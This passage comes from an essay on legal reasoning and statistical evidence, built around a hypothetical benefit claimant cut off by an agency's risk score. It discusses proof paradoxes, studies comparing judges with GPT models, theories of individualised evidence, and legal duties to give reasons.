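Checking for validity can still be worthwhile, because an invalid argument often omits a premise that would be embarrassing to state. Suppose the agency writes, "Another adult is registered at your address, so you are not entitled to the single rate." The conclusion doesn't follow, even given the agency's own rule. To make it follow, the agency would have to add that everyone with another adult registered at their address lives with a partner. It would probably not want to write that in a letter, because it is false of anyone with a lodger.

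### How doubt adds up

Even when each premise of a valid argument is quite probable, the conclusion can be noticeably less probable than any of them. The American philosopher Ernest Adams defined a statement's uncertainty as 1 minus its probability, and showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false. So if three premises each have a probability of 0.95, the conclusion's probability of being false is at most 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the three figures alone guarantee only that its probability of being true is at least 0.85. If the premises are independent, the guaranteed minimum rises slightly, to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about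 0.857. Without independence, twenty premises at 0.95 guarantee no minimum above 0, because their probabilities of being false add up to 1.

This matters for Ms A because her agency compared only the probability that she has a partner living with her, 0.87, with its threshold of 0.80. Suppose that probability is right, and the agency is 0.99 sure that it has understood the rule and 0.95 sure that no exception covers her. The uncertainties of 0.13, 0.01 and 0.05 add up to 0.19, so the probability that she isn't entitled to the money is at least 0.81, barely above the threshold. If there is also a 0.05 chance that her kind of relationship falls outside the legal meaning of "partner", that minimum drops to 0.76. Since the threshold weighs wrongful cuts against wrongful payments, the agency should compare it with the probability that the cut is right.

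The 0.76 is a minimum, because Ms A might be ineligible for a different reason, such as her income, but the agency would then have to make that argument. Lawyers are more confident of some readings of a rule than of others, and the probabilities represent that difference, though the exact figures here are invented. An agency that treats every doubtful reading as certain will overstate its case.

### Proofs that a machine can check

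In mathematics, deduction can provide nearly all of the justification. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and give it to a program called a proof checker, which tests whether each step follows from earlier steps, definitions and axioms by fixed rules. If every step passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the proof began as a lucky guess or came from a language model.

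Adams's bound is discouraging for long proofs. If a proof has a thousand steps and a reader has a 0.001 chance of missing an error in each, the bound guarantees nothing. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. The proof relied heavily on computation, and after years of work the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write the whole proof in a form that a machine could check. This removed practically all doubt about the individual steps.

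AI systems can produce proofs of this kind. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a checker accepted. People could trust the proofs without understanding how the system found them. But people first had to translate the problems into the formal language, and if they had translated one wrongly, the checker could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement. This resembles the problem of classification in law, though mathematical terms have precise definitions, unlike "living with a partner".

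A checker could do the same for part of Ms A's case. Given the rule, the threshold and her records in a formal language, it could confirm that the payment software had applied them correctly, which would be a good way to catch programming errors. But it couldn't establish that a second registered adult was her partner, or that 0.80 was the right threshold. Mathematicians can start from axioms they all accept for the purpose of the proof, but Ms A and the agency disagree about one of the premises the agency would enter.

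### Judges, students and GPT

Whether human judges do what the syllogism requires, given the law and the facts, is a separate question. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested this in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, giving 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers made small changes to the materials, varying which side a precedent favoured and the defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics.

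The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors whom the researchers surveyed had expected it to matter more. The rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision, however, differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The precedent was deliberately weak, so a judge could legitimately have given it little weight, but that doesn't excuse the effect of the defendant's personal characteristics.

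Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of the judges (31, by their count). The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, the opposite of the result for the judges. Students in the same experiment had behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to get the model to decide more like a professional judge, but none worked.

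They then repeated an experiment on a more ordinary legal question. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case. The accident happened in one state and both parties lived in another, so the judges had to choose which state's law to apply. Some judges decided the case as if sitting in Wyoming, where a clear rule selects the law of the place of the accident. The others decided it as if sitting in South Dakota, where a standard selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. A standard leaves more to the judge's assessment than a rule does, but the researchers took this one to require the law of the state where both parties lived. They also varied which party was more sympathetic.

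*AI jako soudce*, in the Czech magazine Computertrends, reports that Posner and Saran found GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92, o4-mini 79, Llama 4 Maverick 75, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50 each. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, on a French technology site, adds that sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges. In two of the eight versions of the case, both set in Wyoming, the judges also followed the law every time.

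Many of these judges were probably deciding by a rule, though the wrong one in South Dakota, even if the French account compares their overall score to tossing a coin. Klerman and Spamann (2024) report that the judges followed the law about 77 per cent of the time in Wyoming and less than half the time in South Dakota. If equal numbers sat in each state, an overall figure of 52 per cent implies about 27 per cent in South Dakota. The judges would then have chosen the law of the place of the accident 77 per cent of the time in Wyoming, where that was correct, and about 73 per cent of the time in South Dakota, where it wasn't. Spamann and Klerman (2023) confirm in a law blog post about the study that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to follow the older rule of the place of the accident.

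The design makes it hard to say why. The state with the clear rule also uses the law of the place of the accident, so judges may follow clear rules more faithfully, or they may simply prefer that law. What counts as an error in South Dakota is also somewhat unclear, because a standard gives judges discretion. Computertrends reports that Posner and Saran themselves warn against treating every departure as carelessness. GPT-5's perfect score there depends on the researchers' view of what the standard requires.

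Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT is the better judge. Norton, an American bankruptcy judge who discusses the GPT-4o study, quotes their claim that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". Human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. Posner and Saran also argue that, since GPT decided much as the law students did, it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. In an April 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

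The general point about bad results is sound. A judge who could never depart from the wording of a rule would have to cut the payment of the woman whose violent former partner forced his way back in. But the experiments give little evidence that the judges departed from rules to avoid such results. In the war crimes case, the judges responded to characteristics that the researchers had chosen because they were legally irrelevant. In the accident case, sympathy made no difference, so the departures don't look like mercy. Posner himself said in his lecture that the judges sometimes made factual or legal errors. The argument from the students assumes that professionals are better than students at this task, which the experiments call into question.

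A departure is easier to defend when the judge says why she is making it. Lord Ellenborough gave the purpose of the Act as his reason for applying it to a married woman, so anyone who disagreed could argue about that purpose, or ask whether the next court would treat a similar case the same way. The judges in the war crimes experiment also gave written reasons. They discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, and none of them mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

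## Statistical evidence and the single case

The judges in those experiments received the facts in a file, but Ms A's agency has to find them itself. Its only support for the second premise of its syllogism, that she lives with a partner, is the score of 0.87. Suppose the score is accurate, meaning that of 1,000 claimants who get it, 870 live with a partner. The agency would then make 130 wrongful cuts if it cut all 1,000 payments, and 870 wrongful payments if it cut none.

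The 0.80 threshold is based on treating a wrongful cut as four times as bad as a wrongful payment. At that ratio, 130 wrongful cuts do as much harm as 520 wrongful payments, which is less than the harm of 870, so the agency should cut. But if a wrongful cut is nine times as bad, the 130 cuts do as much harm as 1,170 wrongful payments, and the agency should not cut anyone's payments. In general, if a wrongful cut is k times as bad, cutting does less expected harm when p > k(1 − p), which rearranges to p > k/(k + 1). A ratio of nine gives a threshold of 0.90, so a score of 0.87 is too low to justify a cut. At Ms A's score of 0.87, the expected harms are equal when k is 870/130, or about 6.7. She could therefore accept every figure the model produces and still argue for keeping her money because losing it by mistake is at least seven times as bad as being overpaid.

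Courts face the same trade-off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, the use of decision theory to model standards of proof goes back to papers by Kaplan (1968) and Cullison (1969). Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) suggests that society regards wrongly making a defendant pay damages as only slightly worse than wrongly leaving an injured person without them. The probability required for liability should then be just over one half, which fits the civil standard of "more probable than not". For crimes, the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the probability required for conviction is 10/11, or about 0.91. Judges disagree about the figure.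 In a survey Thomson cites, almost a third of them translated "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability of 1, which no evidence could reach, and over two thirds as 0.95 or less.

### Which group does Ms A belong to?

So far Ms A has been treated as one of 1,000 claimants with the same score. Suppose she has a lodger. The housing register lists him as a lodger, but the model's data show only whether another adult is registered at her address. Of the 1,000 claimants, 100 have a registered lodger, and 30 of those live with a partner, a frequency of 0.30. Of the other 900, 840 live with a partner, or 0.93. An agency that checked the register would keep paying Ms A. It would cut the payment of a claimant with the same score and no registered lodger, even if its threshold were 0.90.

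Philosophers call the group that supplies the frequency a reference class. Ms A belongs to both the 1,000 and the 100, and both frequencies are correct, so the figures alone don't show which one the agency should apply to her. This is known as the reference-class problem. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, which favours 0.30. But narrower classes soon have too few members for reliable statistics. Suppose Ms A is over sixty, and the agency's files contain only four other claimants over sixty with a lodger, three of whom live with a partner. The frequency is now 0.75, and one more file would move it to 0.80 or 0.60. If the agency keeps narrowing the class until it contains only Ms A, the frequency is either 0 or 1, and the agency can't tell which without knowing whether she lives with a partner.

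Choosing a reference class takes some understanding of how the facts are related. The lodger matters because he accounts for the second adult at her address, but it is much less obvious that her age matters.

Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* discusses *United States v. Shonubi*, a case in which American judges faced this problem. A court convicted Charles Shonubi of smuggling heroin into the country on eight trips. It knew how much he had carried on one of them, and multiplied that by eight to estimate the total for sentencing. He appealed, and the appeal court sent the case back. The prosecution then offered statistics about smugglers arrested at the same airport who had used the same method. Judge Newman of the appeal court sent the case back a second time, because the statistics related to drug trafficking generally and "not to Shonubi specifically". The first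 estimate had used a much narrower class, Shonubi's own trips, but with data from only one of them.

### Gatecrashers, prisoners and buses

Better statistics may not be enough to justify a verdict. Philosophers and legal scholars have constructed cases, often called proof paradoxes, in which a verdict based on statistics seems wrong even though everyone accepts the statistics.

In the gatecrasher case, 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium but only ten bought tickets. The organisers sue John, who attended. Nothing distinguishes him from the rest of the crowd, so the probability that he didn't pay is 0.99. In a case that Charles Nesson published in 1979, 25 prisoners are in a yard with a guard. One of them hides while the other 24 kill the guard, and nobody can tell which one hid. The state prosecutes one of the prisoners, and the probability that he took part is 0.96.

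In the best-known case, a bus causes harm on a city street and nobody sees whose it is, but the Blue Bus Company runs most of the buses in the area. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, put the company's share at 70 per cent and compare this evidence with the testimony of an eyewitness who is right about such things 70 per cent of the time. Courts will usually find against the company on the eyewitness's testimony but not on its market share, although the risk of error is the same.

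The example comes from a real lawsuit, *Smith v. Rapid Transit*. In 1941 a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car and didn't stop. Rapid Transit was the only company with a bus line on that street, but the state's highest court held that a mathematical chance in her favour was not enough. Ordinary people seem to share the court's reluctance. The philosopher Lewis Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed it experimentally and call it the Wells effect.

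### Causes and guarantees

Thomson uses a taxi company, Red Cab, which operates six out of every ten taxis in town on the night that one of them causes an accident. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is unjust to hold someone liable if it would be just luck that the verdict was true.
2. It is just luck unless the court has facts that guarantee the verdict.
3. Facts about an accident guarantee who caused it only if they have the right causal connection to that.
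4. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such connection to this accident.
5. So it is unjust to hold Red Cab liable because of its share of the taxis.

A witness who thought the taxi looked red would supply the connection, because if the taxi was red, that would explain why it looked red to him. So would evidence that Red Cab gave its drivers a drunken party that evening, since the party would help explain the accident. A common cause is also enough. Evidence that a red taxi hit a parked car four blocks further on would count, because the same drunk driver could have caused both crashes. Thomson calls this individualised evidence, meaning evidence that bears on this defendant in particular. It can include statistics. If a company's workforce has a very different racial composition from the local population, the figures suggest an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the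 company rejected a particular applicant.

"Guarantee" is a misleadingly strong word, because Thomson accepts that a witness can be wrong. A civil court only has to think it more probable than not that it has a guarantee, and a criminal court has to be sure of it beyond reasonable doubt. But this makes it harder to see why a guarantee is worth having. If a witness is right 70 per cent of the time, the court runs a 30 per cent risk of having no guarantee and the wrong defendant. A defendant would presumably prefer a verdict based on market share that had a 10 per cent risk of being wrong. Thomson doesn't claim to have fully answered this. She calls the question of why individualised evidence makes people less reluctant "very hard", and says she has considerable sympathy with those who demand such evidence.

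Ms A's score is hard to classify under Thomson's distinction. People who move in together often register at one address and open a joint account, so if she has a partner, that could well have caused both entries in her file. The entries are individualised evidence, though weak, since a lodger would explain the second adult equally well. If the model also raised her score because many people in her district live as couples, that part would be more like Red Cab's share of the taxis. A single score can combine both kinds of evidence, and the number alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

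### Whether the evidence would have been different

Enoch and colleagues begin with a lottery in which you hold one of a million tickets. The draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. You have excellent grounds for thinking that you lost, but most people would deny that you know it. Now suppose you hold a ticket in a smaller lottery and read in the newspaper that a different number won. Newspapers make mistakes, and the chance that you won is again one in a million. In this case, most people would say that you know you lost.

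The probabilities are equal, but if your ticket had won the first lottery, you would still have believed it had lost. If it had won the second, the newspaper would probably have printed your number. Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. A court's finding can be sensitive too. If the bus had belonged to another company, a fairly reliable witness would probably not have said it was a Blue Bus, but the company's market share would have been the same.

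They don't think this is a good enough reason for courts to reject statistics. Suppose you must choose a criminal justice system for your children to live under. One convicts only on sensitive evidence, and the other convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

Their legal argument is about incentives. Suppose John is still outside the stadium and knows that 98 per cent of the crowd haven't paid. If courts convict on that figure alone, they will convict him even if he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. If they require evidence such as a video of him climbing the fence, buying a ticket will protect him. John's thought "if I pay, they won't punish me" is true in advance only if the sensitivity condition holds at the trial: had he paid, we would not have punished him.

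Part of this argument applies to Ms A. If the agency relies on her score, she loses the single rate because of her lodger whether or not she has a partner, so she would lose nothing more by letting a boyfriend move in. The rule also gives her a reason to evict the lodger, which was not its purpose. Incentives for companies are more complicated, as Enoch and colleagues acknowledge. If courts relied on market share, Blue Bus would pay for every unidentified bus accident in the area. Its smaller competitors would pay for none, so they would have less reason to train their drivers well.

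In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the philosopher Martin Smith argues that sensitivity is the wrong test for whether evidence can support a verdict. In his example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of them has paid. Police stop Joe, one of the 100. Suppose Joe stole his television on impulse. If he hadn't, he would have gone home without one and nobody would have stopped him, so the evidence against him is sensitive to his guilt. It still seems wrong to convict him on it. Conversely, suppose a witness with a secret grudge would have blamed Blue Bus whatever she saw. Her testimony is insensitive, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge can reasonably accept it.

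In response to cases like the second, Enoch and colleagues grant that bad testimony can be insensitive but argue that even good statistical evidence is insensitive. Joe's case is a problem for that claim too. It is less of a problem for their argument about incentives, because convicting on the statistics would still give Joe a reason not to take a television, although no reason to pay for one. Michael Pardo has proposed a different condition, safety, which requires that a finding could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend sensitivity against him and repeat their doubts about letting the theory of knowledge decide legal policy.

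### Mistakes that call for an explanation

Smith's own account starts from what people would say if the verdict turned out to be false. If the witness named Blue Bus but the bus belonged to another company, there must be an explanation, perhaps that she lied or that the bus carried a Blue Bus logo. If the court relied on Blue Bus's 90 per cent market share in Smith's example, no explanation is needed, because one bus in ten belonged to another company and this was one of them.

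In Smith's terminology, evidence gives a claim normic support if it would take more explanation for the claim to be false despite the evidence than for it to be true. He proposes that courts should find against a defendant only if the evidence as a whole gives normic support to that verdict. The number of unpaid televisions doesn't give normic support to Joe's guilt, since he could just happen to be the one who paid. So a court should not convict him on this evidence, however many televisions there were. Smith would also keep a probability threshold, because so many things can make a witness unreliable that testimony may be quite likely to be false, even if every falsehood would have an explanation.

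Enoch and colleagues object that it's often unclear what calls for an explanation. In Ms A's case, if she has no partner, something must explain the second adult at her address, but "he's my lodger" is hardly an odder explanation than "he's my boyfriend". They also ask why courts should especially want to avoid mistakes that need no explanation, when other mistakes do just as much damage. Smith concedes that he has no full answer, and he offers his condition mainly as an interpretation of what courts already do.

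### A match in a database

DNA evidence is a good test case because courts sometimes convict on it with little other evidence. In what lawyers call a cold hit, the police find the culprit's DNA at a crime scene, search a database, and get a match with someone who has no other known connection to the crime.

How strong the evidence is depends on how rare the profile is and how many people could have left it. If one person in ten million has the profile and 50 million people could have committed the crime, about five others should match as well. With nothing else to go on, the probability that this man is the source is about 1 in 6. If the profile occurs once in 100 billion people, the expected number of other matches is 0.0005 and the probability rises to about 0.9995. (These figures ignore laboratory errors and close relatives, who are more likely to share a profile.)

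Thomson's paper includes a case that resembles a DNA match, though it doesn't discuss DNA. A witness sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and very tall man commit a murder, and the defendant, Mullins, has all four features. If 100 men in the world have them, there is no individualised evidence against Mullins, because nothing distinguishes him from the other 99. But if the killer also had a single eye in the middle of his forehead, as Mullins does, and statistics suggest that nobody else alive has all five features, Thomson thinks the witness has given individualised evidence against Mullins. By the same reasoning, a DNA match would be individualised evidence if the profile were extremely rare, but not if it were common. That seems right, but it makes her distinction less sharp than it appeared, since only a statistic shows that the causal evidence points to Mullins.

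The DNA match is also acceptable on the sensitivity account. Enoch and colleagues say the police would probably not have found the defendant's DNA if he hadn't committed the crime. Relying on the match also doesn't weaken his incentive to obey the law, because he couldn't have known beforehand that the DNA at the scene would match his whether or not he committed the crime. Smith points out that this reasoning assumes the defendant is the source of the DNA. If he matches by coincidence, the police would have found the match anyway, and the court can't tell whether he is the source or a coincidental match without already knowing whether he did it.

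Smith's condition rules out a conviction on a cold hit alone, because a coincidental match needs no special explanation. He accepts that this could be a reason either to criticise such convictions or to reject his condition. If the probability of guilt is 1 in 6, the condition isn't needed, because no sensible probability threshold would allow a conviction. If it is 0.9995, the condition would require acquitting a man whose guilt is probably more certain than that of many people whom courts convict on eyewitness testimony. This is a serious problem for an account whose main support is that it fits legal practice. The problem is less serious in practice, since the police can look for other evidence after a cold hit and the condition applies to all the evidence together.

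### Whether all evidence is statistical

Legal probabilists would avoid the problem by rejecting the distinction. *Varieties of Legal Probabilism* (Stefaniak and Urbaniak, 2018) defines their view as holding that mathematics, and probability theory in particular, can explicate the standard of legal decisions, and lists the gatecrasher case among the view's main difficulties. Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), defended decisions based on sound generalisations and argued that supposedly individualised evidence depends on generalisations too. A witness's statement that the bus was blue is evidence only because people who say such things, in that light and at that distance, are usually right. Even Laurence Tribe, a leading critic of using mathematics at trials, wrote in 1971 that "all factual evidence is ultimately 'statistical'".

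If so, the reference-class problem affects witnesses too. A witness who identifies buses correctly 70 per cent of the time may be much more accurate by day and much less accurate in the rain. Enoch and colleagues make this point when they explain why they set the problem aside.

Thomson can accept all of this. She agrees that confidence in a causal connection may rest on statistics, so the more often things that aren't red look red to a witness, the less his testimony is worth. She argues that a court can use statistics to judge whether this taxi's colour affected this witness, but that the number of taxis Red Cab owns doesn't bear on that question. Evidence can differ in ways that matter even if, as Schauer rightly says, all of it involves generalisation. *Liability for Possible Wrongs*, an article on the law of causation, takes the more traditional view that a civil court must form a belief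 from evidence specific to the occasion, and can't simply rely on a probability above one half.

Probabilism is also a more modest position than its critics sometimes suppose. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) defend the use of probability in two English family cases against criticism from the Court of Appeal. They argue that probability helps courts avoid contradictions, but they don't claim that it is sufficient or even necessary for good fact-finding.

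Probabilists can even explain much of what is wrong with Ms A's treatment. Suppose a wrongful payment does one unit of harm and a wrongful cut does four. Cutting her payment then has an expected harm of 0.13 × 4 = 0.52, and leaving it alone has an expected harm of 0.87. A visit that reliably settled the matter would avoid both, so the agency should send an inspector if the visit costs less than 0.52 units. The objection is then that the agency cut her payment without making an inexpensive check, which holds whether or not statistics are a special kind of evidence. This doesn't help with the blue bus case, where by stipulation there is no more evidence to find.

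### Two different contrasts

Ms A might complain that a score is only a probability and proves nothing, or that it is about other people. These complaints are easy to confuse, but the first contrasts induction with deduction, and the second contrasts evidence about a group with evidence about her.

An inspector who visits a woman's flat might find a man's razor, two toothbrushes and letters addressed to a man. This evidence concerns her flat in particular, but the inspector's conclusion that she lives with a partner is still inductive. He relies on what he has learned about other homes, and the man may be her brother. If the agency replaced the model with a person, it would have different evidence for its factual premise, but it still couldn't deduce that premise.

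Evidence about a group can also support a deduction. If none of the 1,000 people at the stadium bought a ticket, it follows that John, who was there, didn't, and hardly anyone would object to a court's relying on the ticket count. If ten of them paid, it no longer follows, and people become uneasy about relying on the count. This unease seems to arise when evidence about a group allows for exceptions and contains nothing that bears on whether this person is one of them. It can't arise merely because the evidence is about a group, since that was also true in the first case, or merely because the evidence is inductive, since testimony is inductive too.

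### The right to be treated as an individual

People often object that verdicts like Ms A's violate a right to be treated as an individual. The simplest reading of this right is that the agency should use more information about her. The political philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include statistics. By that test, the agency failed Ms A when it ignored the lodger, and a model with more entries could do better.

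Jorgensen thinks that collecting more personal data misses the point. She cites Lippert-Rasmussen's own observation that personalised treatment can leave people worse off and is in some tension with applying the law equally to everyone. More data may not even improve accuracy much. COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, uses up to 137 features and predicts correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Jorgensen reports that Dressel and Farid got comparable results from a simple formula that used seven. However many features a model uses, it still estimates what one person did from what other people did, which was Judge Newman's complaint in *Shonubi*.

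Benjamin Eidelson, an American legal philosopher, has a more demanding account. He holds that treating people as individuals requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives, and not disparaging their capacity to make their own choices. In *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, Ravid (2026) raises a related worry that risk scores in criminal justice turn an autonomous individual into a predicted object.

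Ms A's own account of how she lives is one obvious piece of such evidence, but her agency's model has no entry for it. The agency could add one, but the model would then weight her word by how often claimants who deny having a partner turn out to be telling the truth. An experienced official may discount her word in a similar way, but he can also ask who the man on the register is and use her answer to decide what to ask next. A chatbot could do this too, but a model with a fixed list of entries can't.

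Reuben Binns, who works on law and computing, has argued that individual justice requires human judgement. He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. A learned model can't do this, because it works by generalising from them. Strictly speaking, the inspector can't either, since he has to draw on his experience to interpret a second toothbrush. Binns's demand is more plausible for questions about what the rule should require than for questions of fact. If Ms A's violent former partner has forced his way into her flat, a model might correctly predict that he is living there, but deciding whether she should lose her money for it isn't a matter of prediction.

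Jorgensen considers several other readings. One, which she takes largely from the philosopher Antony Duff, is that the state must presume people to be law-abiding until their own conduct shows otherwise. She finds this incomplete, because it can't explain what is wrong with sentencing a convicted person according to what other offenders did. On her own reading, the right is a claim to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of public law. The state must be able to justify its procedures to each person subject to them, and it can't do that just by showing that they work well on average. She derives three conditions for using a feature to predict crime:

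- people must be able to control whether they have the feature;
- the state must be open about using it;
- any unavoidable extra burdens must be outweighed by benefits to the same people who bear them.

Many existing systems fail the first condition. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, notes that parental neglect and experience of domestic violence can raise an offender's risk score. Jorgensen doubts that predictions of street crime can meet all three conditions, but thinks predictions of financial crime might. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, builds on Jorgensen's work to reach a stricter conclusion, that punishing people based on predictions infringes the right, however fair and accurate the predictions are.

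Jorgensen wrote her conditions for criminal law, but they are useful for Ms A too. Ms A can control whether she has a lodger, though she would lose his rent without one. Jorgensen quotes Barbara Underwood's earlier warning against predicting from behaviour that people generally consider private, and whom one lives with is surely an example. The agency might object to openness, saying that couples who knew the entries would register one partner at his mother's address. Jorgensen replies to such arguments that secrecy helps only if a feature is loosely connected to what the state is looking for and people can easily change it without changing their real behaviour. Unfortunately for Ms A, a registered address probably fits that description. Jorgensen would still reject almost all secret predictors in criminal law because they place heavy burdens on innocent people, and losing one's income is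 a heavy burden too.

The condition about burdens is the hardest for her agency to meet. The 130 claimants who don't live with a partner benefit a little from a well-run scheme, but nowhere near enough to make up for losing the single rate. If the score only decided whom an inspector visited, as in the Danish system, most of them would lose an hour and perhaps some dignity, and the agency could plausibly defend that to each of them. Repeat visits every few months because the lodger was still on the register would be harder to defend.

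## What the law asks for when it asks for reasons

Whether an agency could defend repeat visits to each claimant is a moral question, but the law determines what it must tell them about its decisions. Some legal duties require an explanation, others require a justification, and some decision-makers don't have to give either. Statutes use the word "explanation" loosely, so the word alone doesn't show which kind of answer Ms A could demand.

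### The grounds the agency gave

*SEC v. Chenery* (1943) arose after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, refused to let a utility company's managers profit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The SEC relied on what it took to be an old judge-made rule about people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found no such rule. The SEC's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court refused to consider them, because a court may judge an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave for it. The SEC reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience with reorganisations. The Court upheld that decision in 1947.

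Suppose Ms A's agency were an American federal one and its letter to her had mentioned only the score. If she sued, its lawyers might find her lease and show that she does live with a partner. The court would normally still send the case back to the agency, which could then make the same cut again and cite the lease.

The Court reasoned that Congress had given the judgement to the SEC, so a court that supplied its own grounds would be making the SEC's decision for it. An appeal court, by contrast, can uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, since both are answering the same question of law.

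So *Chenery* requires a justification that the agency itself adopted. It requires much less explanation, because American courts normally don't ask officials what was really on their minds. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce wanted to add a question about citizenship to the census, and said that the Justice Department needed the data to protect minority voters. The Court thought he could reasonably have decided to ask the question, so he had an adequate justification. But it sent the decision back because the record showed that his explanation was false. He had wanted the question from early on, and his staff had gone looking for a department to request it.

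EU officials must also give reasons for their decisions, under the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, requires reasons clear enough for the person affected to understand the decision and for judges to review it. Under its case law, an institution that gives no reasons breaks a procedural rule even if its decision is right. Clear but mistaken reasons satisfy that rule, though the institution can still lose on the substance.

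Article 41 binds the EU's own institutions and bodies. A national agency such as Ms A's would have to give reasons under national law, or under the general principles of EU law when it applies EU rules. Both *Chenery* and Article 41 allow an agency's reasons to be a prediction or a weighing of costs rather than a deduction, provided that the agency states them.

### One sentence from Paris

The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, used to write judgments that were about as close to syllogisms as any court's. Each judgment was a single sentence, however long. In Ms A's case, it might have read: "Whereas a claimant who lives with a partner is not entitled to the single rate; whereas the lower court found that Ms A's partner spends four nights a week at her flat; whereas she therefore lives with a partner; for these reasons, the Court dismisses her appeal."

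Ms A would want an argument for the step from four nights a week to living together, and the traditional form left little room for one. But the comparative lawyer Mitchel Lasser showed in 1995 that the judge who prepared a case and the advocate general, who advises the court, discussed fairness and policy at length in documents that few outsiders read. In Alexy's terms, the published judgment gave the internal justification, while most of the external justification appeared only in those documents.

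The single sentence was only a custom. The French code of civil procedure requires judges to give reasons and to decide according to the rules of law, but it doesn't prescribe a syllogism. In October 2019 the court replaced the single sentence with numbered paragraphs, and it now gives fuller reasons in some cases, such as when it departs from its precedents.

### Reasons as commitments

France's Civil Code also forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports, and that whoever states it takes on a commitment about other cases. If he was right, judges who give reasons can't entirely avoid laying down general rules.

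Suppose an official tells Ms A that she is losing the single rate because she shares a bank account with another adult. That reason also counts against anyone else who shares an account. If the next claimant shares one with his sister and the official leaves his payment alone, Ms A can ask what the difference is. There may be a good answer, since Schauer thought the commitment held only if there was no sufficient reason to depart from it. But the official now owes Ms A an answer, which she wouldn't if she had cut the payment without giving a reason.

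Such a commitment allows exceptions, so it is weaker than the major premise of a syllogism and compatible with Duarte d'Almeida's account of how courts apply statutes. A court can also try to avoid the commitment. When the US Supreme Court stopped the Florida recount in *Bush v. Gore* (2000), it wrote that its consideration was "limited to the present circumstances". Critics complained that the Court had given a reason it was unwilling to apply again. Their complaint lends some support to Schauer's account of what people expect when a court gives a reason.

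Software is more consistent than most officials, at least until the agency updates it. But if the agency's only stated reason is "you scored 0.87", Ms A can't tell how it will treat a claimant with a lodger next year, or challenge it when it treats one differently.

### Where the law accepts silence

If reasons commit people to decisions they haven't yet thought about, it is sometimes sensible not to give any. A trial judge who has two seconds to rule on an objection can say "sustained" and nothing more. The US Supreme Court turns down thousands of appeals a year, nearly always without comment, and prosecutors seldom have to say why they didn't charge someone. Giving reasons takes time, and a hasty reason may bind later decision-makers to something nobody has examined properly.

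A jury can send someone to prison for life without giving a reason. The European Court of Human Rights considered this in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet of taking part in the murder of a politician. The jury answered 32 yes-or-no questions about eight defendants, and only four of the questions concerned him. Those four were so general that he could not tell which evidence had persuaded the jurors or how they thought his role differed from the other defendants' roles.

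The Court found Taxquet's trial unfair, but it did not require juries to give reasons. It held that a defendant must be able to understand the verdict, and that other safeguards can make this possible, such as the judge's directions, precise questions to the jury and a right of appeal. If the judge had asked whether Taxquet supplied the gun and whether he knew what it was for, anyone could have deduced the verdict from the jurors' answers and the law. That deduction would provide an internal justification, but it wouldn't show why the jurors believed he had supplied the gun. Belgium now requires its assize courts to state the main reasons for a jury's verdict.

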